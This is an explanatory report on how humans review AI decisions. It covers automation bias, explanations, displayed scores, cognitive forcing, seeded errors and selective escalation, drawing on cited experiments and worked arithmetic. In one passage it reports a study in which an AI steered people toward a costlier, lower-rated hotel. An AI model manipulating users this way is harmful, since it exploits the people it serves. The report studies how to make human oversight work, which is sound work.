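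Explanations can also lead people to override more without helping them choose the right cases. According to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to reject a recommendation when the explanation drew attention to gender instead of features relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their overrides were no more accurate.

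Explanations are probably most useful when they are much quicker to check than the case itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which checking an AI's summary and explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people simply accepted its answer. A note such as "rash reported on page 31" would let the insurance reviewer check the claim in seconds, much as verified quotations helped the judges in the debate experiments. But the redesigned agent display had links to the evidence and its users caught no more errors, so links are not always enough.

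Explanations also help only if reviewers choose to read them. Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as loan officers and reviewed real applications for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to learn why the AI considered one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender influenced the assessment. They skipped the explanation more often when their bonus depended on the loan being repaid.

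### Displayed scores

A score can change how a reviewer reads the record, even when she reads all of it. In *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, Du, Liu and Xian (2026) asked 214 university teachers to mark the same student paper. Before reading it, each teacher saw a report from an invented AI-text detector that gave the paper's AI content as either 7% or 87%. For about half of the teachers, the report also showed four conventional sentences in red and recommended checking them.

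| Reported AI content | Average mark without highlighting | Average mark with highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 73.3 | 71.9 |
| 87% | 60.6 | 51.6 |

The high score alone lowered the student's grade by almost 13 marks out of 100. Highlighting lowered it by another nine when the score was high but made no significant difference when the score was low. After a high score, the red sentences apparently looked like proof, even though they contained no errors and similar phrases occur in many student papers.

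The teachers rated the paper's logical structure 4.5 out of 7 after a low score without highlighting and 2.9 after a high score with highlighting. A teacher who believes that a student didn't write a paper may have good reason to mark it down, but its logical structure doesn't depend on who wrote it.

The size of the effect in ordinary marking is uncertain. The experiment used one paper and two extreme scores, no real student's mark depended on it, and only 16 of the teachers had used such software before. Every group saw a report, so part of the effect may have come from the 7% score raising marks, in addition to the 87% score lowering them.

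A university could avoid the problem by hiding the score until the teacher has entered a mark. In a long queue, the scores help identify which cases deserve attention, so the software can use them to choose cases for review without showing them to the reviewer.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Hiding the advice at first is one form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, others had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs led people to follow fewer wrong suggestions than they did when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Participants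 gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) cites a similar result by Bansal and colleagues, who found that people working with an AI did worse if it gave its answer and reasons before they had tried the problem.

A newer test is less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI steered people towards a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative. Half of the people without protection chose it. A well-timed warning reduced this to 13%, but the same warning combined with cognitive forcing did not reduce it significantly. The two warnings didn't differ significantly in effect, so the forcing may have done no harm. Still, the result is a reason to test an extra step before requiring it.

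Judging first can also make people too attached to their own answers, as may have happened with the radiographers and students who mostly kept their first diagnosis even when the AI was right.

*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that enforces this order. The reviewer must finish her own evaluation before the program shows her the AI's. It then displays the two side by side, highlights the differences and supplies excerpts from the document, so she can focus on the disagreements. It does not highlight mistakes that she and the AI both made.

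The main drawback is the time it takes the reviewer to read every file herself, so the method suits a small selection of cases. A hurried reviewer could also enter a careless first answer just to see the system's answer. The organisation can detect this if it has some cases with known answers.

### Seeded errors

Airport security uses such cases routinely. Most baggage screeners will never see a real bomb, so their employer can't use real bombs to measure how many they would miss. Software called threat image projection therefore inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. If the screener reports it, the software displays a message that the threat was artificial. If she clears the bag, it shows her what she missed. The software records the result in both cases.

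The inserted images let the employer estimate the catch rate, and they give screeners feedback that they almost never get from real threats. They also make threats appear more often, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Feedback may have helped Dissanayake and colleagues' participants in the same way.

Suppose an employer plants 50 wrong decisions in a summary queue and reviewers catch 30. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, but 50 cases leave a lot to chance. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

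0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)

which gives 46% to 74%. To halve the width of this interval, the employer would need 200 seeded errors. It could get a useful average for a department this way, but five errors per reviewer would reveal little about any one of them.

Adding two seeded errors a day to a queue of 400 would produce 50 in five working weeks and raise the share of wrong decisions only from 2% to about 2.5%. Fifty errors are enough to measure the catch rate, but two a day are probably too few to change how often reviewers expect an error.

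More seeds do not help if they are easier to find than real errors. In the insurance example from the beginning, the summary showed only a quarter of the errors, and the reviewer caught about 23% of all errors. If the employer planted only errors that a careful reader could spot in the summary, the same reviewer would catch about 55% of the seeds (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.5). The employer would believe that its review caught more than twice as many real errors as it did.

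Real errors that somebody found by reading complete files make better seeds. The employer can remove the names and put the cases back in the queue with the same misleading summaries. These seeds still leave out errors that nobody has recognised.

Seeding also takes more work in an office than at an airport. An invented insurance claim needs a believable patient file, because the reviewer may open it and will soon learn to recognise patients without a history. If the reviewer approves the planted decision, the employer must also stop it before it takes effect. An insurer can withhold a letter to an invented patient, but an army or a domestic violence unit shouldn't plant false information about a real person in a live case. They would have to use separate exercises, where reviewers know they are being tested and probably pay more attention.

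*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers with cases known to be wrong. It also recommends that, where an employer measures output, overriding the system should not hurt a reviewer's career. Otherwise, her response to a planted error would reflect her fear of missing her target as well as how well she reads.

### Fewer cases, read in full

A reviewer with too little time to read every file can glance at all the summaries or read a selection of files. The reviewer in the insurance example has six hours for 400 decisions, eight of them wrong. If she divides her time equally, she has 54 seconds per decision, too little to read a file. Under the earlier assumptions, a quarter of the errors show in the summary and she notices half of those, so she catches one of the eight. If she instead spends five minutes on each file, she can read 72 files and detect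 80% of the errors in them.

| What she does in six hours | Expected errors caught out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Glances at all 400 summaries | 1.0 |
| Reads 72 files chosen at random | 1.2 |
| Reads 72 files that include half of the wrong decisions | 3.2 |
| Reads 72 files that include a tenth of the wrong decisions | 0.6 |

Sending cases to full review according to a rule is called selective escalation. It beats glancing at everything if

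s > v·g / d

where s is the share of wrong decisions among the cases the rule selects, counted as a share of all wrong decisions, and the other letters have the same meaning as in the catch-rate formula. Here the threshold is 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 16%. If the summaries showed 80% of the errors instead of 25%, a glance at each would catch 3.2 and the rule would have to find more than half of the wrong decisions to do better. Escalation is therefore most useful where summaries are poor and the system gives a reliable sign of doubt.

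Escalating the cases where the system is least certain can miss errors caused by missing information. In the insurance example, the system denies claims that score above 0.8, so this rule might send the reviewer claims that score between 0.7 and 0.9. It would not send the claim from the patient with the rash, which scored 0.91 because the doctor's letter was missing from the system's data.

To find errors of this kind, the organisation has to read a random sample of the files that the rule did not select. Suppose the reviewer reads 60 escalated files a day and 12 random files from the other 340. If the rule finds half of the eight errors, about 1.2% of the remaining decisions are wrong. In 25 working days she would read 300 random files, which would contain three or four errors, and she would detect about three. Those few errors show the organisation what its rule overlooks, so it can change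 the rule.

Without the random sample, the organisation would know only about errors among the escalated files, and a rule that missed most errors would make the system look better than it is. But a small audit can also give false reassurance. Even if 300 random files contained no errors, the error rate among the remaining decisions could be as high as 1%, or more than three errors a day.

Under escalation, most decisions take effect without human review, including 328 of the 400 in this example. That may breach a law that requires individual review, such as Arizona's, and under the GDPR the organisation would need one of the exceptions that allow automated decisions. The MASAI trial avoided this by having at least one radiologist read every mammogram, which takes more staff time than escalation alone.

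### Whether adding a person helps

All these designs assume that a reviewer improves on the system's decisions. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment in which reviewers made decisions worse, in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict from short personal profiles how well other people had done in a maths test. The students could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both were equally accurate on average, and the two estimates for each profile were almost identical.

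When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, 66% chose to use the model. When they could adjust the estimate, seven percentage points more did. They also felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and when they did adjust estimates with large errors, they tended to change them less.

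The ability to override therefore made the algorithm more acceptable without improving its results. One possible reason is that the students had no information that the model lacked. The model would make large errors on unusual people, such as someone who is excellent at maths but whose profile suggests a poor student. The students reviewing it would see the same profile and have no reason to change the estimate. A call worker in Allegheny County, by contrast, had heard a report that was not available to the tool.

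*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks where people created something, such as a text, tended to show gains.

People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with. In an experiment on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. People who are good at a task are apparently also better at judging when to trust the AI.

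Beck and colleagues' newer results fit this pattern. Accepting every claim about emissions would have been right for only three of the seven tables (43%), while participants were right about two-thirds of the time. Lane and colleagues found that AI helped people screen ideas, but they compared people using AI with people working alone, so the result doesn't show whether people using AI did better than the AI alone.

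Pooled experiments can't settle the question for a particular office, because laboratory participants usually have no file to open or anyone to phone. But they do suggest that as systems improve, reviewers run a greater risk of adding more errors than they remove. The insurance reviewer catches 1.8 of the eight errors in her queue, so she reduces total errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 1.8 correct decisions a day. If a better system made two errors in 400 and she caught the same share, she would correct about one every two days. One mistaken override every two days would then cancel out her work, if both kinds of mistake do equal harm. An insurer that considers a wrongful denial ten times as harmful as an unnecessary payment could accept up to ten unnecessary payments for each wrongful denial she stops.
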